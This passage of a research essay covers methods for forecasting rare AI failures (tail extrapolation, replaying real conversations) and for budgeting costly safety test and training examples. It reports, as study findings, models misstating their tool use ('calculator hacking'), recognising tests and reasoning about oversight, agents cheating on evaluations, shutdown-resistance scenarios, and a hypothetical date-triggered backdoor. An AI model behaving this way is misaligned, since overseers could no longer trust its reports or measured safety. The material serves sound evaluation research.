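The 1.7% is easy to check by hand. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by two thirds. It goes from −13.8 for one query in 100 to −9.2 for one in 1,000, −6.1 for one in 10,000 and −4.1 for one in 100,000, and e^−4.1 is about 1.7%.

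### How often the forecast is right

For the misuse tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes a single calculation, but a model could phrase the same information in many other ways.

When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

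An underestimate is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. For misuse, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In a second set of tests, models with many different system prompts chose between an acceptable action and an unacceptable one, such as resisting a shutdown. The forecast was too low 22% to 24% of the time in those tests.

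The researchers also ran a smaller test that counted any answer containing the key information. In some cases, the highest probability passed 50% only in the larger set of queries. The forecast had predicted this in three out of four such cases.

### What later work found

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 normally takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer by taking answers from a deliberately less safe version of the same model and reweighting them, the correction used in accelerated driving tests. Reweighting works better here than for simulated users because a lab can calculate exactly how likely each version of its model is to write a given answer. The method requires access to the model's weights. Pernice and Aranguri report a 30-fold saving with a related method on Qwen 3 4B.

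Angell and colleagues used their more efficient estimates to study the effect of wording. They had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. Some rewordings changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, in one case raising it from about one in eight million to 28%. A test with one wording per subject can therefore miss most of the risk on that subject.

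They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both parts. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but gives little evidence of how well it works on new subjects.

Jones and colleagues' forecast did worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

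The analysis separates three sources of error. Chance variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can push it either way. The third source is a test that contains no example of a rare, risky kind of prompt that users will send, which always makes the forecast too low. In the invented example with 100 risky queries in a million, a random test of 1,000 queries would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line would describe only the harmless majority.

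Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts were less often too low, possibly because one language model wrote all their queries on a topic from the same instructions. A small sample of those queries probably represented the rest well, but real users are more varied.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts it faced were especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts contained 0.14 of these attacks on average, and a simulated deployment of 891 prompts contained about three. Training cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. A gentler version cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. But the training prompts included the rare kind, so a lab still has to find or produce such examples.

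In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers, so the probability of each prompt is well defined. They could estimate how often models produce extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. The estimates varied substantially with the method of generating prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. A lab needs prompts from real users to estimate those rates.

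### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has such prompts in its logs. In June 2026 it described a method called Deployment Simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain in detail:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
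3. Let the new model write the next answer.
4. Have another model search the answers for new kinds of failure and count the known kinds.
5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of failure, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about tool use. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

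The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
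| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false statements about tools would triple. It missed the rise in emotional reliance, and its prediction for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

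OpenAI calls these forecasts pre-registered. The team registered forecasts before release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones after release, before looking at the results. It later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the method look worse.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. They looked at types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between two models. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 changes (92%), and the usual test predicted 7 (54%). Three of the five cases that separate the two methods involve extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on that content in the usual test, so the test could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the simulation was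 right about 9 of 10 changes and the usual test about 7.

The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates about as accurately as a simpler method, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simpler method had a smaller error for 9 of the 20 kinds of failure, and its average error was no worse. The simulation did have the smaller error in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A lab most needs to know about these cases, but it can't tell in advance which they are.

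The team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that users' requests were the same. Most of the largest errors remained, so those errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, and Williams and colleagues expect better engineering to remove much of the gap.

### The rarest failure a replay can measure

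OpenAI puts the limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain one failure on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. A service with ten million messages a day would have 50 failures daily. In a replay of the same size, the forecast for reinforcing delusions or mania would be based on about six answers.

Failures that nobody has described yet have to be more common before an automatic search can be expected to notice them. For its check of real traffic after release, the team assumed that the search would recognise any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times. It wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any new kind, allowing for up to ten of them. A kind that appears 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the total risk for ten kinds is about 5%. In about 700,000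 conversations, 20 appearances is a rate of one in 35,000. By the same rule, the limit for 200,000 conversations would be one in 10,000.

The search found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's traffic. The evidence that the search works comes from GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking. When Williams and colleagues simulated that release in retrospect, the search found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have known about it before release. This is only one case, and calculator hacking was a fairly common failure.

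### Replays with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent's next step may depend on files, websites and programs that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

It gave this imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool replies and read-only access to network services. A second model then had to pick the real continuation of each session over the simulated one. The second model chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

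When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, its failure rates were similar to those in the real sessions. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A lab can therefore test agents realistically without rebuilding every tool, but only on work that an earlier agent has already done, and only if the lab has a record of the files that agent worked on.

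### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. The team measured it three ways in GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each record and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for safety and, separately, for reasoning about who might be checking its work.

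| Source | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The judge relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. In the tests for scheming and cheating, the monitors also found that the model's thoughts about oversight often influenced its actions.

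This recognition can bias a measured failure rate. Let s be the share of situations that a model takes for tests, r_test its failure rate when it believes it is being tested, and r_real its failure rate when it believes the situation is real:

measured rate = s × r_test + (1 − s) × r_real

Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 5% of all others (invented figures). If it classifies 99% of a lab's artificial scenarios as tests, the lab measures a failure rate of 0.15%. If it misclassifies only 5% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate in real use is about 4.8%, over 30 times as high. Testing a million more scenarios of the same kind would only make the 0.15% estimate more precise.

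Scenarios that a language model writes in bulk are therefore weak evidence about behaviour in real use, however many there are. The size of the bias is uncertain, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. The bias may also run the other way, making failures look more common than they are, if the model treats an artificial scenario as fiction and plays the villain. Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem, and costs a lab with its own logs little more than the computing.

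### When outsiders have no logs

Regulators and independent researchers can't replay private conversations. In OpenAI's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. Its users agreed in 2023 and 2024 to publish their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real traffic.

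About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the three models in Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Forecasts made with WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With WildChat, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the real rate, although the old conversations contained no examples of it.

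For failures connected with agents' work, such as false claims to have finished a task, the forecasts' errors were about 37 times as large as for other failures. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages. Outsiders therefore have the weakest evidence about agents and long conversations, and realistic examples of these are also expensive to produce.

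Public data allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four labs answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, and the two tests ranked them almost identically. Petri uses invented scenarios to look for severe failures, so ordinary chats may also reveal something about severe risks. Alternatively, both rankings may largely reflect common faults such as poor refusals. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models.

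### The blind spots

Deployment Simulation can discover a failure nobody has thought of, but it can't measure one that happens once in ten million messages. Extrapolation can estimate the rates of rarer failures, but only for a behaviour the lab has already defined and can score. A lab could combine the two methods by measuring elicitation probabilities on replayed conversations and extrapolating from them. As a related improvement, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the uneven sample.

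Both methods assume that future use will resemble the sample. Even without a new model, use changes from week to week. For the typical kind of failure in OpenAI's data, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Extreme cases are especially sensitive to such changes. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst cases that differ by any amount, because a tiny share of new queries can change the maximum.

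A new product can bring queries that earlier conversations don't contain. People don't ask a chatbot to send email if it can't, so their conversations don't test how a successor that can send email will behave. Some current use is missing too, because Williams and colleagues left out business customers, software developers who access the models directly, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which some people may choose for their most sensitive questions.

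Replay only partly solves the problem for long conversations. It can start from the hundredth message of a real exchange, which would otherwise take weeks to produce, but the new model writes only the next answer, after the previous model's earlier ones. If the new model would have slowly strengthened a user's delusion over those weeks, the replay can't show it. In early experiments, the team found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates, though rare gradual failures might not have affected those estimates much.

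Determined attackers deliberately break the assumption. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* (2026) argues that most safety tests systematically understate the danger because they allow only a few attempts, while attackers can automate thousands. If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting the failure each time, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A lab can account for repeated attempts with a query it knows, but an attacker may also invent a new one after seeing how the released model responds.

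A failure may also depend on something that no current conversation can contain, so no sample of today's traffic, however large, would reveal it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton argues that for such cases, examining a model's internal workings is more promising than observing its answers.

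## How should a lab pay for the costly cases?

A lab that knows which cases its data covers poorly still has to decide how many examples of each kind to buy. The best split depends on whether the examples are for testing, where the goal is to measure the failure rate precisely, or for training, where the goal is to prevent as much harm as possible.

### Dividing a test budget

Suppose the lab sorts situations into kinds and gives kind k a weight w_k. This is the kind's share of real use, multiplied by the harm of a failure if the lab wants a harm-weighted figure. It buys n_k test examples of that kind at a cost of c_k each and measures the failure rate r_k. The overall rate is the sum of w_k × r_k, and its variance, a measure of its uncertainty, is

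V = Σ w_k² × σ_k² / n_k

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of individual results within kind k. In a pass-or-fail test, it equals √(r_k × (1 − r_k)), which is at most 0.5 and is close to zero when the system almost always passes.

The lab wants the lowest V for a fixed budget B = Σ c_k × n_k. One more example of kind k lowers V by about w_k² × σ_k² / n_k², so one more dollar lowers it by w_k² × σ_k² / (c_k × n_k²). If a dollar did more for one kind than for another, the lab could improve the estimate by moving money between them. At the best division this quantity is therefore the same for every kind, which means that

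n_k is proportional to w_k × σ_k / √c_k

*Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints* (Wright, 2019) gives this result for surveys, along with a version for whole numbers.

If two kinds of examples have the same weight and spread, but one costs $1 per example and the other $100, the lab should buy ten cheap examples for each costly one, because the square root of 100 is 10. It then spends $100 on the costly kind for every $10 on the cheap kind. With $11,000, it buys 1,000 cheap examples and 100 costly ones. If it divided the money equally, it would get 5,500 and 55, and the variance would be 67% higher. With an equal split, the lab would need about $18,400 to match the precision of the best division.

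The spread for each item is unknown before the test, so *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes estimating it with a small pilot and using the estimates to allocate the rest of the budget. This can badly underestimate the spread when failures are rare. If a pilot of 20 costly cases finds no failures, the estimated spread is zero, and the lab would buy no more of them under this rule. By the 3/n rule, however, the failure rate could still be as high as 15%, which would make the spread about 0.36. A cautious lab would use 0.36 instead of zero.

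*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) analyses a similar weakness in Neyman allocation, the version of the rule without unit costs. In a limiting case, the rule never sends a prompt to a human if the automatic judge is certain about it, even if a mistake would do harm. The proposed design sets a minimum for every prompt, and this minimum rises with the possible harm.

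Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimated the spread by having a smaller model answer each question ten times and checking how often its answers agreed. They then added 0.75 to every estimate so that no group would be sampled too little. Since the spread is at most 0.5, no group was sampled at more than 5/3 the rate of another. On average, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision. They tested it on knowledge and reasoning questions whose answers a program could check, so the saving may differ for safety tests.

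Sometimes grading is the expensive step. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for choosing which items to send to an expensive grader when a cheap one scores the rest. The benefit depends on how accurate the cheap grader is, how much the expensive grader's scores vary, and how unevenly the cheap grader's errors are spread across items.

### Dividing a training budget

For training, the lab needs to know how quickly errors fall as it buys more examples. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, assume that the loss on each kind falls as a power of the number of examples, and they use an optimisation program to choose the purchases. If the exponent is the same for all kinds and training on one kind doesn't affect another, the answer is a short formula. Let the total harm be

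H = Σ v_k × n_k^(−β)

The harm at stake, v_k, is the harm kind k would do if the lab had only one example of it. The exponent β measures how quickly the harm falls as the lab adds examples. With β = 0.5, the lab needs four times as many examples to halve the harm.

One more dollar spent on kind k lowers H by β × v_k × n_k^(−β−1) / c_k. Setting this equal for all kinds gives

n_k is proportional to (v_k / c_k)^(1/(1+β))

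For the same two kinds, with equal harm at stake and β = 0.5, the lab produces 100^(2/3), or about 21.5, cheap examples for every costly one. It therefore spends about 4.6 times as much on costly examples as on cheap ones.

If an attacker looks for the weakest kind of case and uses only that, neither formula applies, and the lab has to lower the largest of the terms v_k × n_k^(−β) instead of their sum. It should keep spending on whichever kind has the largest term until the terms are equal. If v is the same for both kinds, the lab ends up with equal numbers of examples, whatever they cost.

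| Way to divide $11,000 | Cheap examples | Costly examples | Share of money spent on costly ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 5,500 | 55 | 50% |
| Rule for training, β = 0.5 | about 1,950 | about 90 | 82% |
| Rule for measuring | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| Equal numbers, against an attacker who picks the weaker kind | about 109 | about 109 | 99% |

On these assumptions, a lab that divides its money equally buys too few costly examples. But the training result depends strongly on β. With β = 0.1, more examples of either kind barely help, and the lab should spend only 1.5 times as much on the costly kind as on the other.

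The same formula applies to the invented lab from the section on crowding out, which split $100,000 evenly between one-cent requests and $200 office examples. If both kinds have the same harm at stake and β = 0.5, the next dollar would do about 141 times as much good if spent on office examples rather than requests. The lab would do best to spend about $96,400 on 482 office examples and $3,600 on 355,000 requests.

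Real learning curves are less regular. Tae and Whang describe a first region, where the model has too few examples to do better than guess, and a last region, where more examples no longer help. In their experience, tens of examples are enough to get past the first region. At $200 per office example, a lab would spend a few thousand dollars before learning anything about the curve.

Adding examples of one kind can also change the loss on other kinds. When Tae and Whang added only photographs of white men to a set of faces, the loss rose for most other groups but fell for white women, whose photographs were similar. They therefore buy in rounds, re-estimate the curves after each one, and limit how far a single round can change the balance between kinds. This method beat both buying equal amounts for every group and topping up every group to the same size. Unit costs in the experiments differed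 by at most a factor of 1.5, so the results don't show how the method handles the 100-fold differences that matter here.

The formulas also assume a fixed price per example. But for agents, a lab either builds an environment or doesn't, and the formulas apply only to the price of each additional task in it.

### What a costly example is worth in cheap ones

Transfer changes the calculation, because cheap examples may also improve behaviour in the costly cases. Let m be the number of additional cheap examples that would improve performance in the costly cases as much as one costly example. The lab should buy the costly example only if

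c_costly < m × c_cheap

A small pilot purchase can estimate m:

1. Set aside a test made of costly cases.
2. Train on increasing numbers of cheap examples and fit a curve to the test scores.
3. Add a few costly examples to one of these training sets and test again.
4. Use the curve to find how many cheap examples would give the same score, subtract those already in the set, and divide by the number of costly examples added.

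In a hypothetical case, a lab has 8,000 cheap examples and a score of 70, and the score rises by two points each time the lab doubles its cheap examples. Adding 50 costly examples raises the score to 76. Getting the same gain from cheap examples would take three doublings, to 64,000, which is 56,000 more than the lab has. Each costly example is therefore worth m = 56,000/50 = 1,120 cheap ones. If a cheap example costs one cent, a costly one is worth buying for less than $11.20.

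A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of m. If the true gain were four points instead of six, m would be 480, and at eight points it would be 2,400. The value of m also changes as the lab buys more examples. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) used a similar measure, the amount of target-task data that would help as much as earlier training on other text. It found that this amount depended on the size of the model and on how much target data the model already had.

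Ashok and May (2024) ran such a pilot in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, with 200 human-written examples on tasks that involve checking claims or answering questions about a text. The values of m in the table are their results divided by 200.

| Dataset | Synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones (mean) | m from the mean | m from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 1,155 | 6 | 1 |
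| ROPES | 17,333 | 87 | 30 |
| WANLI | 17,671 | 88 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 1,410 | 185 |

The paper reverses the price condition for WANLI, advising human annotation if a synthetic example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one. In fact, a human example may be worth buying even if it costs many times more than a synthetic one.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) gives prices to compare with these values. It estimates $1.30 for a human example and about one cent for a synthetic one, a ratio of roughly 130. At those prices, human examples would be worth buying for FairyTaleQA but not for the other three datasets. Labeling accounted for nearly all the cost of the synthetic examples. For the helpfulness data, $1,053 of the $1,068 went to a judge model.

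Banerjee and colleagues also trained three small models on each source, spending the same amount on each. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off or fell. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only in two of the three models. It never overtook synthetic data on summarisation. Once more synthetic data stops helping, no number of additional cheap examples can match a costly one that still helps, so m has no upper limit. A lab that estimates m early, while cheap examples still help, may wrongly conclude that it never needs the costly ones.

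Ashok and May found that replacing just 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the results. Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures mostly did worse than the better of the two sources alone, but they spent 95% to 99% of the money on human data, so their results don't show what happens when a little human data is added to a large synthetic set. Human data can also be poor. Training on one set of preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse.

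*When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compared three ways to add a training example in mathematics and physics. A new real question helped most, followed by another answer to an old question, and then a question that a model had made from old ones. Similarly, in Sangfor's monitors, examples of a new threat helped far more than further rounds on other threats.

None of these studies measured m for a costly safety case, and the closest evidence is mixed. Anthropic's advice conversations worked as well as a far larger set of test-like scenarios, but a redesigned probe performed nearly as well as one that cost 22 times as much to train on long inputs. A lab should therefore compare costly examples with every cheaper remedy it has, including a change in design.

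### What examples cost

Most published prices come from sellers, journalists and analysts. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training environments. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reported the price of website copies that agents practise on. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (Angelo, 2026) lists pay at Mercor, which hires experts to write and grade AI training material.

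| Item | Published price |
|---|---|
| One hour of a bilingual worker's time | from $10 |
| One hour of a Mercor expert's time, on average | $86 |
| One hour of a finance expert's time | up to $150 |
| One training task for an agent | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A working copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights to an environment or task | four to five times the ordinary price |

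The hourly figures are workers' pay. According to Sacra, a research firm for investors, contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor's customers pay, so an hour of work at $86 costs a lab roughly $123 to $143. The red-team bounties described earlier ranged from about $5 per success in an open contest to over $400 per success against a trained and monitored model.

Running a training task may cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that computing costs $2,400 for a task used five times, with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens per use at $15 per million tokens. Mechanize sells such tasks and has an interest in the conclusion, but the calculation is still relevant to the unit cost. With computing included, a $200 task costs $2,600 and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, which is about 1.7 times as much rather than ten times. The more expensive task may well be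 the better purchase if it is more realistic or covers a new situation.

Costly cases also differ greatly in price. The 430 to 900 hours behind the Korean safety test would cost $4,300 to $9,000 in wages at Mercor's lowest rate and $37,000 to $77,000 at its average rate. Even $77,000 is about a quarter of the price of one copy of Slack. Missing examples are therefore one of the cheaper gaps to fill in languages that a model already handles well.

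Agent examples look like better value when the lab already owns the environment. Labs buy copies of office software to make their agents more capable, and Barber and Denain expect rapid growth in office tasks. A lab that has paid for a copy of Slack could add 100 tasks about leaking confidential messages for $20,000 to $200,000, because another team's budget already covers the fixed cost of the environment.

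Budgets are much harder to find than prices. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on computing for running its models and $2.9 billion on staff. The breakdown does not list data or safety separately. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the year from September 2025. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by an investment firm, estimates that the company actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year on them. The first figure is a plan and the second is an estimate of current contracts, but the gap of more than tenfold shows that outsiders know little about what the company spends.

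Suppliers' revenue gives a rough idea of the size of the whole market. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that one supplier, Handshake, was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from $550 million. Most of this work is meant to make models more useful. Leading labs do not publish what they spend on safety examples, how they split that spending between cheap and costly kinds, or how many of each they hold. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check whether a lab's spending comes close to meeting either rule.

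### What automated safety research changes

If AI agents could produce the costly examples, the prices above would soon be out of date. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten failures with public tests, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to attacks on refusals. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received scores on three to five tests. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results.

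The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

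The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea on the seven failures for which experienced researchers also submitted ideas. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

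An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, but the $4 excludes the computing for training. With training included, agents in an earlier Anthropic project cost $22 an hour, or about $18,000 for 800 hours. At that rate, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $700, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. Using agents would still save money, but much less than one would expect from comparing $4 with $150.

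The agents also needed little data. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. About 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets raised that model's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimised for that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence about other situations. Still, a shortage of training examples no longer looks like the main obstacle for failures that a lab can measure.

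Costly cases are different because the agents depend on tests that someone else has built. Chen and colleagues write that the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against" when a failure has no test. One test isn't enough, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for a single test. If a lab needed three to five tests plus a hidden one, each with 100 agent tasks costing $200 to $2,000 each, it would pay between $80,000 and $1.2 million for the tasks alone before the agents could start.

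Time is a second limit. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure because each attempt was short. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for three days, 150 attempts would take 90 days even with five running at once.

A method can also score well on a small test by luck. Suppose a lab can afford only 20 costly test cases, and each of 150 methods has a true pass rate of 50%. There is a 59% chance that at least one of them will score 80% or higher. An automated search that tries 150 methods therefore needs more test cases than a human team that tries three. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by agents, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

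So far, automation has mainly made it cheaper to fix the failures labs can already measure. That should shift spending towards the costly cases. If the price of the cheap kind in the earlier example falls from $1 to 10 cents, the costly kind's share of the budget under the training rule rises from 82% to 91%. But a lab that judges progress by its test scores may instead spend the savings on the same ten failures.

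Agents would narrow the gap directly if they could build the missing tests. Chen and colleagues propose a system that turns a few records of a new failure into a realistic test, but they have not built it. One researcher told Barber and Denain that AI-written copies of websites were often too buggy to be useful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks people can't check well, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. The lab would then wrongly believe it had succeeded. A test of a six-week mental-health crisis, written and graded by agents, could contain such errors, so clinicians would have to check at least a sample of it against real cases.

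### Who else could pay

Several labs need many of the same costly examples, but a single lab may have too little reason to buy them. Suppose a dataset of crisis conversations costs $3 million and would be worth $1 million to each of five labs (invented figures). Together the labs would gain $2 million by buying it, but any lab that bought it alone would lose money. Each would also prefer to let the other four pay. This is the free-rider problem, and it gets worse if a lab expects its competitors to benefit as much as it does.

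Labs already share some costs through their suppliers. When a startup sells the same environment to several labs, each pays a quarter or a fifth of the price of exclusive access. Labs have also shared some testing directly. Anthropic has released its auditing tool Petri as open source, and in August 2025 it published findings from a pilot alignment evaluation exercise with OpenAI. Tools are easier to share than examples because a tool reveals little about where a particular model fails.

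Secrecy is the most practical objection to sharing the examples themselves. Barber and Denain found that labs build some environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Misuse is a more serious objection, because a collection of working attacks would help attackers, and answers about weapons are dangerous in themselves. Real crisis conversations also contain very private information. And if every lab trains on the same collection, every model may end up with the same gaps, so an attack that gets past one is likely to get past the others.

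Labs can avoid some of these dangers by having a trusted host keep the examples, run each lab's model on them and return only failure rates by kind. Anthropic's collaboration with the NNSA on nuclear questions worked on a related principle. Using a host suits testing much better than training, because a lab can't train on examples it never sees.

Public institutes are well suited to hosting public tests because they can pay for examples that no single lab would buy, and governments can give them access to secrets and legal permissions that companies lack. American and British government institutes have already taken part in the public contest on prompt injection. One objection is that taxpayers would be paying for something that profitable companies should fund. Charging companies for testing would address this, and the new British law on testing image generators allows such fees. A harder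 problem is that a lab may cut its own spending once a public test exists. An institute could reduce that temptation by testing only for the kinds of failure that labs are least able to cover themselves.

Requiring labs to disclose their testing and training coverage would cost the public less. For each kind of situation, a lab could report its estimated share of use, the number of training and test examples, the failure rate and the margin of error. Readers could then see, for example, if a lab had tested a million short requests but only twelve long conversations. But a rule that rewards large counts would encourage labs to buy cheap variations of one setting, in line with Holmström and Milgrom's model, so reports should also include the number of independent settings. Publishing a list of untested dangers would help attackers, so labs would have to give the most sensitive entries to a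 regulator or auditor in confidence.

An outside auditor could check the table by drawing its own examples and keeping them hidden from the lab. If the lab chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has an incentive to be lenient. A common fund that assigns auditors to labs would reduce that incentive. Auditors also need access to real traffic, since public chat data gave much poorer forecasts for agents than for ordinary conversations.

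The audit itself would be affordable for a large company. By the 3/n rule, bounding an agent's failure rate at 1% in one kind of situation takes 300 tasks without a failure. At published prices, those tasks would cost $60,000 to $600,000, plus the cost of the environment. For 1,000 kinds of situation, the tasks would cost $60 million to $600 million, or 0.6% to 6% of Anthropic's estimated expenses in 2025. At the lower end, finding enough qualified people to write and grade 300,000 tasks would probably be harder than finding the money.
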